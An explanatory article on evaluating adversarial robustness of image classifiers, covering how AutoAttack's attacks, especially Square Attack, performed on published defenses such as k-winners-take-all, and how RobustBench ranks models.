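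Even with this limit, Square Attack is slow on robust models, because it uses all 5,000 of its queries on every image on which it fails. If a model has 73.71% robust accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, those failures take 7,371 × 5,000 = 36,855,000 queries. That is a little over ten hours on hardware that can classify 1,000 images a second. Images on which the attack succeeds add to the total, but there are usually few of them on such a model.

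The three gradient-based attacks take 100, 900 and 900 steps on each survivor, or about 14 million steps across all survivors. Each APGD step requires one forward pass through the network to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient. If FAB-T needs about as many passes per step, the three attacks need about 3,800 passes per survivor, compared with 5,000 for Square Attack. This is consistent with Melis and colleagues' finding that adding Square Attack roughly doubled the number of model evaluations.

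### Changes to the ensemble

Croce and Hein's paper exists in two main versions, and the ensemble changed between them. Square Attack is the only member that stayed the same:

| Attack | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 5 runs | 1 run |
| APGD, DLR loss | 5 untargeted runs | 1 run for each of 9 targets |
| FAB | 5 untargeted runs | 1 run for each of 9 targets |
| Square Attack | 1 run, 5,000 queries | 1 run, 5,000 queries |

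Version 1 of AutoAttack was weaker than the evaluation in the defense's own paper on only one model. Alayrac and colleagues (2019) had reported 56.30% robust accuracy for it, while AutoAttack found 56.92%. The 2019 evaluation ran PGD 20 times toward each of the nine wrong classes, with 200 steps per run, or 36,000 steps per image. In response, Croce and Hein added targeted versions of APGD and FAB to their four attacks and reached 56.01% with about a sixth of that computation. They offered the six attacks as an optional, more computationally intensive test called AutoAttack+.

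In August 2020, AutoAttack's developers made the targeted attacks standard and moved the untargeted DLR and FAB runs to AutoAttack+. Ecosyste.ms' *AutoAttack* page, a copy of the project's documentation in a software directory, lists speed, accuracy and datasets with many classes as the reasons. Untargeted FAB has to consider the boundary with every wrong class at every step, which means 9 boundaries on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. FAB-T considers only one boundary per step. The new ensemble takes more gradient steps per surviving image than the old one (1,900 instead of 1,500), but its FAB steps require less computation.

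The switch lowered the measured robust accuracy of most CIFAR-10 models. The Alayrac model fell from 56.92% to 56.03%, and the Zhang and Xu model, on which APGD had struggled, fell from 38.57% to 36.45%. A few results rose slightly, meaning the attack was weaker. On the MNIST network from TRADES, for example, robust accuracy rose from 92.76% under version 1 to 92.81% under version 2. Targeted attacks had already shown almost no benefit on MNIST, and version 2 drops four of the five cross-entropy runs.

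For models with random components, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for every APGD step. They dropped FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can make the attack fail. Square Attack needed 20 forward passes to evaluate each square, so they reduced the search to 1,000 iterations. This still takes 20,000 forward passes per image, four times as many as the standard version.

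The modified Square Attack did poorly. It reduced the accuracy of a randomized ensemble by Wang and colleagues (2019) from 82.39% on unaltered images to 78.61%, while APGD-CE reduced it to 48.81%. On the published schedule, the squares would never have become smaller than 10 pixels a side in only 1,000 iterations.

The released code's version for randomized models omits Square Attack. Ecosyste.ms lists its components as APGD with the cross-entropy loss and APGD with the untargeted DLR loss, each with 20 averaged gradients. An evaluator who uses this version therefore has no gradient-free attack to compare against when checking whether the averaged gradients are misleading.

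In March 2021 Croce and Hein added a version for the L1 norm, with new forms of APGD and Square Attack. The L1 norm limits the sum of all the changes, so an attack can't use the usual approach of changing every pixel value by the full budget. With a budget of 12, for example, an attacker could change 12 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values from 0 to 1, or change all of them by about 1/255.

### What the fixed schedule costs

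AutoAttack's schedule depends only on the number of queries, so it is the same for every image and model. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) tested how much better Square Attack could do if it adapted. Their version, Meta Square Attack, uses two small neural networks to control the search. One sets the size of the next square, based on how many queries the attack has used and how often recent squares have helped. The other chooses the signs for red, green and blue, based on which combinations have been helping.

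The researchers trained both controllers on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using its gradients. During an attack, the controllers need only the target model's scores, so masked gradients don't affect them. The size controller learned to shrink the squares more slowly when many recent ones had succeeded, which makes sense because there is little reason to work on details while large changes still help. On one model, the color controller favored squares that shift all three colors in the same direction. It chose each of the two directions about 18% of the time, compared with 12.5% in the original attack.

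The table shows the accuracy that three versions of Square Attack left after 5,000 queries, each tested alone on 1,000 images:

| Model and threat model | AutoAttack's schedule | Original schedule, rescaled | Meta Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L∞ | 53.6% | 50.8% | 49.8% |
| Huang and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L∞ | 58.5% | 57.3% | 56.8% |
| Ding and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L2 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 75.8% |
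| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10, L2 | 78.6% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ImageNet, L∞ | 48.1% | 48.6% | 45.8% |

Yatsura and colleagues tested 16 CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ norm. On average, AutoAttack's schedule left about 2.1 points more accuracy than Meta Square Attack did. Most of that gap can be closed without machine learning. The original schedule, rescaled to 5,000 queries and starting with squares that cover 30% of the image, left 1.7 points less accuracy than AutoAttack's, and the learned controllers removed only another 0.4 points.

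The rescaled schedule isn't a better default for every setting. Under the L2 norm, it did about a point worse than AutoAttack's schedule on both models in the table. On the ImageNet model, the two schedules were too close to rank after 5,000 queries, but AutoAttack's was about 5 points ahead after 500. Meta Square Attack beat both in all five rows.

A 2-point gain for Square Attack alone may not change AutoAttack's final result. The full ensemble reduces the robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' model to 43.21%, below the 49.8% that Meta Square Attack reached. A better schedule would lower the final accuracy only if it broke images that survived the three gradient-based attacks, and Yatsura and colleagues didn't test how often that happens. Their 16 models were all robustly trained, and gradient-based attacks usually work well on such models. The fixed schedule could matter more on models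 with masked gradients, where those attacks leave more images that Square Attack can break.

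## What Square Attack added in tests of published defenses

Most of the evidence on Square Attack's role comes from the study in which Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack. They ran each of its four attacks separately on 49 published models. Square Attack was the best of the four on MNIST. On other datasets it was usually the weakest, and the gradient-based attacks exposed the worst defenses without it.

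### How Croce and Hein ran the study

The 49 models had no random components. Of these, 43 were trained to resist L∞ changes and six to resist L2 changes. Croce and Hein downloaded 42 of the models, got four from the researchers who built them, and retrained three using published code. The study isn't a complete survey because some researchers didn't reply or couldn't provide a model.

Croce and Hein ran each attack on the full test set, or on 1,000 images for ImageNet, and then compared the combined result of all four attacks with the reported accuracy.

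This comparison is imperfect because some papers measured their reported accuracy on only part of the test set, and the retrained models are not the exact networks that the original papers tested. The retrained MNIST model from Taghanaki and colleagues (2019) had the largest drop in the study, from a reported 64.25% to 0%.

AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the reported figure on 48 of the 49 models. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model by Qin and colleagues (2019), whose accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation. That evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

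### Reported accuracies that only Square Attack beat

The table counts the models on which each attack got below the reported accuracy, was the only one of the four to do so, or left the lowest accuracy of the four:

| Attack | Below reported accuracy | Only attack below it | Lowest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| APGD-T | 45 | 2 | 33 |
| FAB-T | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| Square Attack | 16 | 3 | 9 |

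The last column leaves out two models on which two attacks tied at 0%. (The paper's text gives 21 for APGD-CE and 17 for Square Attack in the first column, which doesn't match its own results.)

The three models on which only Square Attack beat the reported accuracy are all MNIST models:

| MNIST model | Reported | Best gradient-based attack | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
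| Gowal and colleagues (2019) | 93.88% | 93.93% | 92.88% | 92.83% |
| Ding and colleagues (2020) | 92.59% | 94.58% | 91.42% | 91.40% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.62% | 90.57% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

Square Attack alone beat the reported figures by 1.00, 1.17 and 1.06 points, and the full ensemble beat them by 1.05, 1.19 and 1.12. Croce and Hein mistakenly list a difference of 2.42 for the Gowal model. That figure belongs to the model one row higher in their table.

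In two of these cases, gradient-based attacks could have beaten the reported accuracy without Square Attack. On the Gowal model, APGD-T missed it by only 0.05 points, or five images out of 10,000. The three gradient-based attacks might have beaten it together, since they don't all fool the model on the same images. When Croce and Hein ran APGD-CE five times instead of once, accuracy fell to 93.81% on the Gowal model and 89.40% on the Mądry model, both below the reported figures.

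The Ding model is the only clear case of Square Attack making a difference. Without it, Croce and Hein would have had no reason to doubt the model's reported robust accuracy of 92.59%. Five runs of APGD-CE left robust accuracy at 93.51%, and none of the other gradient-based attacks in the study came within 0.9 points of the reported figure.

### Why Square Attack does well on MNIST

Square Attack reduced accuracy more than any other attack on eight of the nine MNIST models and tied with APGD-T at 0% on the ninth. Its largest lead was on a model by Jang and colleagues (2019), where it reduced accuracy to 88.00% and the best gradient-based attack reduced it to 93.56%. Outside MNIST, it was the strongest attack on only one model, a CIFAR-10 network with a defense called k-winners-take-all, which makes the network's output jump when the input changes slightly.

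Part of the explanation may lie in the thresholding that networks learn when they are trained to resist L∞ changes on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust networks and found that the first layer used only three of its 32 filters. Each of the three had a single nonzero weight, so it looked at one pixel at a time. Tramèr and Boneh worked out what these filters compute. Two of them have roughly the form

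$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha\,(x - 0.3))$$

and the third has a threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.3. Here x is the pixel value, α is a positive constant, and ReLU replaces any negative number with 0.

Under an L∞ budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black background pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, so all three filters still output 0 and the gradient through them is also 0. The attacker can use these pixels to influence the network only through the other filters, whose weights are tiny.

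The network learned the thresholds through adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but simple PGD made it misclassify every test image.

The thresholds better explain why gradients fail in other norms than why Square Attack leads under L∞. Tramèr and Boneh argue that the loss under L∞ is flat but smooth, and that gradient-based attacks can still make progress on it. They tested their own L∞-trained network on 1,000 images, using PGD and attacks that use only the predicted label. Under L2, accuracy was 78.1% after PGD and 14.0% after a label-only attack. Under L∞, it was 91.1% after PGD and 98.5% after a label-only attack, so gradients were a clear advantage there.

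The filters are also an unreliable sign of masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) examined MNIST networks trained against several norms. Networks with thresholding filters were often more vulnerable to gradient-free attacks, but the number of filters was not consistently related to masking, and some networks with more filters resisted the attacks better than networks with fewer.

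Another possible reason is that gradient-based attacks often get stuck on MNIST. In Croce and Hein's tests, going from one run of APGD-CE to five lowered accuracy by 1.17 points on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, but by only 0.19 points on their CIFAR-10 network. The starting point therefore matters more on MNIST, as one would expect if the attack often gets stuck there. The L∞ budget is also about ten times larger on MNIST (0.3 instead of 8/255), so attacks have a much larger region to search.

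But restarts don't close the whole gap. On the Jang model, the best gradient-based attack with five restarts still left robust accuracy at 92.15%, about 4 points higher than a single run of Square Attack did. The study doesn't establish the cause of the remaining difference. Researchers have inspected the filters of only a few MNIST networks, and the nine models in the study came from quite different training methods, including two designed to make robustness provable.

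### How many images only Square Attack fooled

Croce and Hein don't list which images each attack succeeded on, but their totals set an upper limit on how many successes Square Attack added to the ensemble.

APGD-T left the Jang model with 93.56% accuracy, and all four attacks together left it with 87.99%. The difference is 557 images, so Square Attack fooled the model on at most 557 images that all three gradient-based attacks missed. The number may be lower, because APGD-CE or FAB-T may have succeeded on some of the 557.

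Square Attack alone reduced this model's robust accuracy to 88.00%, and the three gradient-based attacks together broke one more image. On each of the other eight MNIST models, they broke between 0 and 16 more. Square Attack alone would have given nearly the same results as AutoAttack on this dataset.

On most other models, Square Attack had little left to add:

- On 27 of the 49 models, it can have lowered AutoAttack's result by at most 0.1 points.
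- On all six L2 models, it added nothing, because APGD-T alone left the same accuracy as the full ensemble.
- It can have added more than 1 point on only 11 models: six MNIST models, the k-winners-take-all network, and four other CIFAR-10 models. On those four, the limit is between 1.09 and 2.17 points, and some of that probably belongs to gradient-based attacks that succeeded on different images.

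Melis and colleagues measured the contribution directly by adding one attack at a time. Their example of masked gradients was the k-winners-take-all network, and the other three models were adversarially trained. The table gives the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that each model misclassified, with ε = 8/255 under L∞ and random starting points:

| Model | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square Attack |
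|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.0% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| k-winners-take-all | 65.6% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% |

The first two models are convolutional networks and the third is a vision transformer. Melis and colleagues repeated the test with and without random starts, with and without EOT, and under the L2 norm for the three adversarially trained models. Across the resulting 24 attack sequences on those three models, Square Attack added one image in total. On the k-winners-take-all network, it added 96 to 109 images in each of four sequences, while FAB-T added none.

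On the WideResNet under L∞, the two APGD attacks took about nine minutes, while FAB-T and Square Attack took another 32 minutes and found no new adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models and using the full ensemble only when an evaluator suspects masking.

This advice is hard to follow because evaluators of a new defense often don't know whether its gradients are misleading, and comparing gradient-based attacks with a gradient-free one is one way to find out. Melis and colleagues also tested only CIFAR-10 models. An evaluator who followed their advice on MNIST could have missed several points on adversarially trained models. Even on CIFAR-10, finding no additional images among 1,000 is statistically compatible with up to about 30 among 10,000, or 0.3 points, which can be enough to change the order of two similar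 models on a leaderboard.

To save computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB-T as ineffective on the models it tests but keeps Square Attack. It also uses only a quarter of the test images and 40 APGD steps instead of 100. The resulting accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench.

### Where gradient-based attacks did much better

On the CIFAR-10 model of Carmon and colleagues, Square Attack left 66.63% accuracy and APGD-T left 59.54%, a difference of 709 images. Gaps of 7 to 10 points were typical for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under L∞. On an ImageNet model by Engstrom and colleagues (2019), Square Attack left 46.8% accuracy and APGD-T left 27.7%, a gap of 19 points.

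Square Attack did worst against a defense by Pang and colleagues (2019) that combines three networks and trains them to differ from one another. At ε = 0.02, one version kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack but 0.01% under APGD-T, a gap of over 88 points. Croce and Hein give Square Attack's worst failure as 70 points, probably because they took the figure from their main table, which doesn't include this model.

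Finding the largest overestimates in the study didn't require Square Attack either. AutoAttack brought the accuracy of 13 models more than 10 points below the reported figure. APGD-T alone would have exposed all 13, with a drop of at least 11.5 points on each. Square Attack alone would have produced a drop of more than 10 points on only two, the k-winners-take-all network and the retrained Taghanaki model. On six of the 13, it didn't bring accuracy below the reported figure at all.

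Square Attack can still help an evaluator notice that another attack has failed. A second defense by Pang and colleagues (2020) kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but only 35.82% under Square Attack. A white-box attack shouldn't leave accuracy 54 points higher than a black-box attack does, so an evaluator who saw these two results would have known to try another loss. APGD-T reduced accuracy to 0%. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than APGD-CE did on seven of the CIFAR-10 models, including this one.

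But comparing Square Attack with a white-box attack doesn't always reveal that a reported robust accuracy is too high. Kim and Wang (2020) reported 57.23% for their CIFAR-10 model. APGD-CE, a white-box attack, left 56.64%, close to the reported figure, and Square Attack left 61.30%. The white-box attack was stronger, as it should be, so neither result looks suspicious. Yet APGD-T left only 35.93%, and all four attacks together left 34.22%.

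### Randomized defenses

Croce and Hein tested randomized models separately, using the averaged versions of APGD and Square Attack. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

| Model | No attack | Reported | APGD-CE | Square Attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (2019) | 82.39% | 51.48% | 48.81% | 78.61% | 45.56% |
| Yang and colleagues (2019), adversarially trained | 84.9% | 52.8% | 30.1% | Not run | 26.3% |
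| Yang and colleagues (2019), standard training | 87.2% | 40.8% | 21.5% | Not run | 18.2% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 47.6% | 11.69% | 79.32% | 9.92% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 41.8% | 9.15% | 79.25% | 8.15% |
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 19.8% | 7.19% | 73.12% | 6.36% |

The last three are versions of a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues (2020). Their reported accuracies are approximate, because Croce and Hein had to estimate them from results at other budgets. The two models by Yang and colleagues were so slow that Croce and Hein evaluated them on only 1,000 test images.

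Accuracy under Square Attack was never close to the reported accuracy. At the smaller budget of 4/255, the three JEM models had 89% to 90% accuracy under Square Attack and 43% to 49% under APGD-CE.

Randomness explains only part of this. Croce and Hein found that it had little influence on JEM-0, so they attacked that model with the ordinary versions of the attacks, using five restarts and no averaging. Square Attack still left accuracy at 73.12%, ten times as high as APGD-CE did. They then reused the same altered images on JEM-1 and JEM-10, so they never ran Square Attack directly on those two models.

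### Results by attack in recent papers

Researchers can also use a weak result for Square Attack to argue that a defense's gradients are sound. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a small module that rescales a network's internal signals. They ran AutoAttack's member attacks separately on a CIFAR-10 model, found that Square Attack was the weakest, and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

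The module raised the model's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 47.51% to 57.01%, a gain of 9.5 points. Under AutoAttack, accuracy rose only 3 points, from 44.28% to 47.28%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore disappeared under stronger attacks, and checking that the white-box attacks beat the black-box attack had not revealed this.

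## The k-winners-take-all defense

Outside MNIST, Square Attack made its largest difference on k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), a defense that deliberately masks gradients. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) started from the view that a highly accurate network will always have adversarial examples, so in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* they tried to make these examples hard to find instead of removing them.

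The defense changes one component of the network. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and applies a simple function to them before passing them on. The usual function, ReLU, sets negative activations to zero. k-WTA keeps the k largest activations in the layer and sets all the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

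Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fixed the fraction of activations to keep, γ, instead of the number k. With γ = 0.1, a layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 activations keeps the largest 6,553 of its 65,536 activations and sets the rest to zero.

### How a small change makes the output jump

Suppose a layer has two activations, A = 3.0 and B = 2.9, and k = 1. The layer keeps A and outputs (3.0, 0). If a change to the image raises B by 0.2, to 3.1, and leaves A unchanged, the layer keeps B instead and outputs (0, 3.1).

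Suppose the rest of the network computes the margin as 4 − A − 2B, using the values after k-WTA. (These weights are invented.) The table shows what happens when an attack raises one activation or the other:

| Change | Before k-WTA | After k-WTA | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.0, 2.9) | (3.0, 0) | 1.0 |
| Raise A by 0.2 | (3.2, 2.9) | (3.2, 0) | 0.8 |
| Raise B by 0.2 | (3.0, 3.1) | (0, 3.1) | −2.2 |

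At the starting point, the gradient of the margin is −1 for A and 0 for B, because a very slightly larger B would still be set to zero. A gradient-based attack would therefore raise A, which widens the gap between A and B with every step and makes the margin negative only after A has risen by more than 1.0. Raising B by just over 0.1 would make it larger than A and fool the model, but the gradient is correct only while A is larger than B.

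Xiao and colleagues worked out the size of such a jump. When activation j overtakes activation i, the two have almost the same value, x\*, and the input to the next layer jumps by

$$(W_j - W_i)\,x^*$$

where W_i and W_j are the weights that the next layer applies to each activation. In the example, the weights are −1 and −2 and x\* is 3.0, so the margin jumps by −3.0, from 1 to −2. Keeping fewer activations makes x\* larger, since an activation then needs a higher value to be kept, and this makes the jumps larger too. With ReLU, both activations would pass through and raising B by 0.2 would change the margin by only 0.4.

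In a deep network, a swap in an early layer changes the input to every later layer and can cause more swaps there. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) plots the margin of a k-WTA network as an image changes by up to 0.1% in a random direction. Even over this small range, the margin stays nearly level, jumps, and then stays nearly level again. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the pixel range, so an attack crosses many jumps within it.

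### The argument for robustness

Xiao and colleagues argued that the jumps are so close together that an attacker can hardly avoid them. They proved a theorem about one layer with m inputs, l activations and random weights. Suppose the layer is wide enough that

$$l \ge \Omega\left(\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\,\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\right)$$

where Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". Then, with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, the layer keeps a different set of activations for every input x′ whose squared distance from x is at least a fraction β of the squared length of x. (The distance ignores any change that just scales all the inputs up or down, since scaling doesn't affect which activations are largest.) The wider the layer, the smaller the change that is certain to cause a swap.

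The same formula gives a reason not to make γ too small. For a layer of fixed width, a smaller γ makes each jump larger but spreads the jumps further apart, so gradients can be useful over a longer distance. In the researchers' tests, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was highest when γ was about 0.1.

They also expected k-WTA to withstand BPDA, which replaces an operation without useful gradients with a smooth one when computing gradients. They knew of no smooth function that approximates k-WTA well, and an attacker would have to use the substitute in every layer, so its errors would accumulate.

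The jumps do little harm to training, even though training also follows gradients. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss over many images. A small change to the weights causes swaps for only a few of those images, so the jumps have little effect on the total. Xiao and colleagues found that k-WTA networks trained without difficulty, except that training converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or less.

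The theorem covers only a single layer before training, and it concerns how easily the set of kept activations changes, not how many of the resulting images the network misclassifies. Jumps also don't obstruct an attack that only evaluates the network on both sides of them. The case for k-WTA therefore depended on experiments and whether they included the right attacks.

### Why the original tests looked convincing

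Xiao and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 networks with PGD and three other gradient-based attacks at ε = 0.031, just under 8/255. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of the four left, with γ = 0.1 for k-WTA:

| Network | Training | ReLU | k-WTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 43.6% | 50.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 0.0% | 12.3% |
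| DenseNet-121 | Adversarial | 46.3% | 52.4% |

ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 are common convolutional designs. k-WTA did better in every row, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only a few points lower.

Xiao and colleagues knew that a black-box attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack, and they checked for this with a transfer attack. They trained a second copy of a network from a different random start, created adversarial examples against the copy, and used them on the original. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-WTA kept 67.2% accuracy under this attack. The white-box attacks reduced accuracy further, so the researchers saw no sign of gradient masking.

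But the transfer test could have revealed a problem only if the white-box attacks had left accuracy above 67.2%. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. Two networks with the same design can represent images quite differently, and adversarial examples for one often don't fool the other. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the transfer test as weak.

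Xiao and colleagues mentioned attacks that repeatedly query the target network itself, but they considered these less effective than gradient-based attacks and didn't run any. That expectation is reasonable for an ordinary network but was a poor one for a network built to make gradients useless.

Tramèr and colleagues also found problems with the white-box tests. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts, although restarts can often lower accuracy by another 10 points or more. Two of the attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, searched for small L2 changes, but the tests measured robustness to L∞ changes.

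### One model under AutoAttack

Croce and Hein tested the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 that Xiao and colleagues had released. Its reported accuracy was 52.4%. The released network classified 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 81.6% in the paper, so it may come from a different training run. This can't explain much of the drop in the results below:

| Attack at ε = 0.031 | Accuracy left |
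|---|---|
| No attack | 79.28% |
| FAB-T | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| APGD-T | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four attacks | 18.50% |

Gradient-based attacks were enough to show that the reported robust accuracy was too high. APGD-CE gave a figure 12 points lower, and APGD-T gave one 20 points lower. An evaluator who ran only these attacks would have concluded that the defense was weaker than reported but still gave the model a robust accuracy of about 32%.

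Luck seems to explain much of these attacks' success. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps on a k-WTA network, the loss fluctuated and the attack appeared to find adversarial examples by chance. Croce and Hein's results for the DenseNet fit this description. Five runs of APGD-CE left 32.38% accuracy, almost 8 points less than one run, while extra runs made little difference on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Ordinary PGD with five restarts also did better on the DenseNet with very large steps, which make it closer to a random search. Steps of 2ε left 34.19% accuracy, compared with 36.32% for steps of ε/10. On the Mądry network, the larger steps did worse.

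Neither FAB-T nor five runs of the untargeted version fooled the model on any additional images. Croce and Hein don't explain why, but the likely reason is that FAB uses the gradient to estimate both the distance and the direction to the decision boundary. On a k-WTA network, the gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance, so both estimates are nearly meaningless. FAB can also search outside the budget, so some of the adversarial examples it finds may be too far from the original image to count.

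Square Attack left the lowest accuracy of the four attacks, probably because its comparisons between images include the effect of the jumps. In the example with two activations, a square that happened to raise B by 0.2 would take the margin from 1.0 to −2.2, and the attack would succeed.

Croce and colleagues report that Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient-based attacks had run. The drop was at most 13.84 points, which is the difference in accuracy between APGD-T and the full ensemble. Square Attack therefore fooled the model on between 1,000 and 1,384 test images that the other attacks had missed. The gradient-based attacks succeeded on 194 images on which Square Attack, run by itself, had failed.

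### What more queries revealed

The 18.50% estimate was still far too high. When Croce and Hein reran Square Attack on 500 images, with 10 restarts of up to 10,000 queries each instead of one run of 5,000, accuracy fell to 8.0%. Croce and colleagues later got 7.40% with 30 restarts and, according to RobustBench, one run of APGD-CE.

The two results agree closely. On a sample of 500 images, 8.0% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The amount of computation was probably similar too. Ten restarts take up to 100,000 queries per image, and 30 restarts take up to 150,000 if each has AutoAttack's usual limit of 5,000. Croce and Hein increased both the restarts and the queries per restart at once, so their test doesn't show which mattered more.

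Restarts help because each one begins with different random stripes and tries different squares. These random choices can determine whether the search finds an adversarial example on a function with so many jumps. If one run has a 5% chance of fooling the model on a given image, 30 independent runs together have a 79% chance.

AutoAttack's result therefore overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 11.1 points, which means that at least 60% of the images it counted as robust were not. Croce and colleagues rightly argue that AutoAttack didn't fail completely, because it showed that the model was much less robust than reported. The large drop under Square Attack was also a clear sign of masking, which led them to add an automatic warning to AutoAttack. But detecting the masking took far fewer queries than measuring its full effect. The 18.50% figure did not indicate how much further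 accuracy would fall, and 7.40% is also only an upper bound.

### An attack that averages over the jumps

Running Square Attack for longer requires no knowledge of the defense. Tramèr and colleagues instead designed an adaptive attack against k-WTA, one of the 13 defenses they broke. They reasoned that k-WTA makes the gradient at a single point useless but leaves a broader trend in the loss, which an attacker can recover by averaging over a larger region.

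At each step, they drew 20,000 random perturbations, in pairs δ and −δ, with a standard deviation of σ = 8/255 for each pixel value. The usual way to estimate a gradient from such pairs is to compare the loss at the two points:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \delta_j\,\bigl[L(x+\delta_j) - L(x-\delta_j)\bigr]$$

Here M is 20,000. Each pair moves the estimate toward δ if the loss is higher at x + δ than at x − δ, and toward −δ if it is lower. The result approximates the gradient of the average loss around x. Like the total loss in training, that average changes smoothly even if the loss itself jumps.

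The two activations from earlier show why this works. Suppose uniform random noise changes B by up to 0.2 in either direction and leaves A at 3.0. If B starts at 2.9, it overtakes A in a quarter of the draws, and the average margin is about 0.2. If B starts at 3.0, it overtakes A in half the draws, and the average margin is −0.6. The average margin falls as B rises, so the attacker can tell that raising B helps, even though the ordinary gradient for B is zero.

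The paper's text proposes finite differences, as in the formula above, but its printed formula averages the network's ordinary gradients at the noisy points. *Beware the Black-Box* accepts the printed formula and says that Tramèr and colleagues suggested a query-based attack without running one. The printed formula also divides by σ, which makes sense for finite differences but not for a plain average of gradients, so it may be a misprint. The two methods aren't equivalent when a function has jumps. In the example, averaging ordinary gradients would show that B matters, because B is the larger activation in some of the draws, but it would miss the jump, which causes most of the fall in the margin.

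Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps at ε = 8/255 on two ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1. Accuracy fell to 0% on the network with standard training and to 0.16% on the adversarially trained one, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported about 50%. The attack uses 2 million noisy copies of each image, 400 times AutoAttack's query limit for Square Attack. This takes at least 33 minutes per image on hardware that can classify 1,000 images a second.

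The 0.16% doesn't apply to the DenseNet, which Tramèr and colleagues didn't attack. RobustBench notes this and lists 7.40% as the lowest known figure for that model. The DenseNet may well have almost no robustness either, but the published results don't establish that.

k-WTA made the ResNet-18 less robust. The 18-layer ResNet of Wong and colleagues, which used adversarial training alone, kept about 43% accuracy under AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the jumps may themselves create adversarial examples by pushing the scores across the decision boundary where an ordinary network would be confidently correct.

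k-WTA also interferes with adversarial training. A network learns to resist only the adversarial examples that it encounters during training, and Xiao and colleagues generated these with eight steps of PGD. Because k-WTA made PGD unreliable, the network probably trained on many images that were much easier to classify than the worst ones within the budget.

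## RobustBench's entry rules and its Square Attack warning

The k-WTA DenseNet is still on RobustBench, in 94th place out of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models under the L∞ norm. RobustBench lists both AutoAttack's result and a lower one from the longer attack, and marks AutoAttack's result as potentially unreliable because of the large drop under Square Attack.

### From submission to rank

To add a model to RobustBench, researchers must have a public paper or preprint about their method and share the model's checkpoint, the file that contains its trained weights. They run RobustBench's evaluation code, which saves the results in a file, and submit a request on GitHub. The maintainers then run AutoAttack on the checkpoint themselves. They also accept models without a checkpoint for a limited time if the researchers have run AutoAttack, but they label these results unverified and may remove them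 later.

Researchers can keep a checkpoint private by emailing it to the maintainers, who then add the model to the leaderboard but not to the Model Zoo, RobustBench's collection of downloadable models.

The project page by Croce and colleagues shows the file for a CIFAR-10 model by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020). It lists 85.34% accuracy on unaltered images, a reported accuracy of 58% and an AutoAttack result of 53.42%. The reported figure doesn't affect the ranking, which places the model 65th with 53.42%.

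Anyone can submit a result from a stronger attack. If the robust accuracy under that attack is lower than under AutoAttack, the maintainers enter it as the best known robust accuracy, which determines the model's rank. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, for example, RobustBench credits an attack called MALT with reducing the top model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image.

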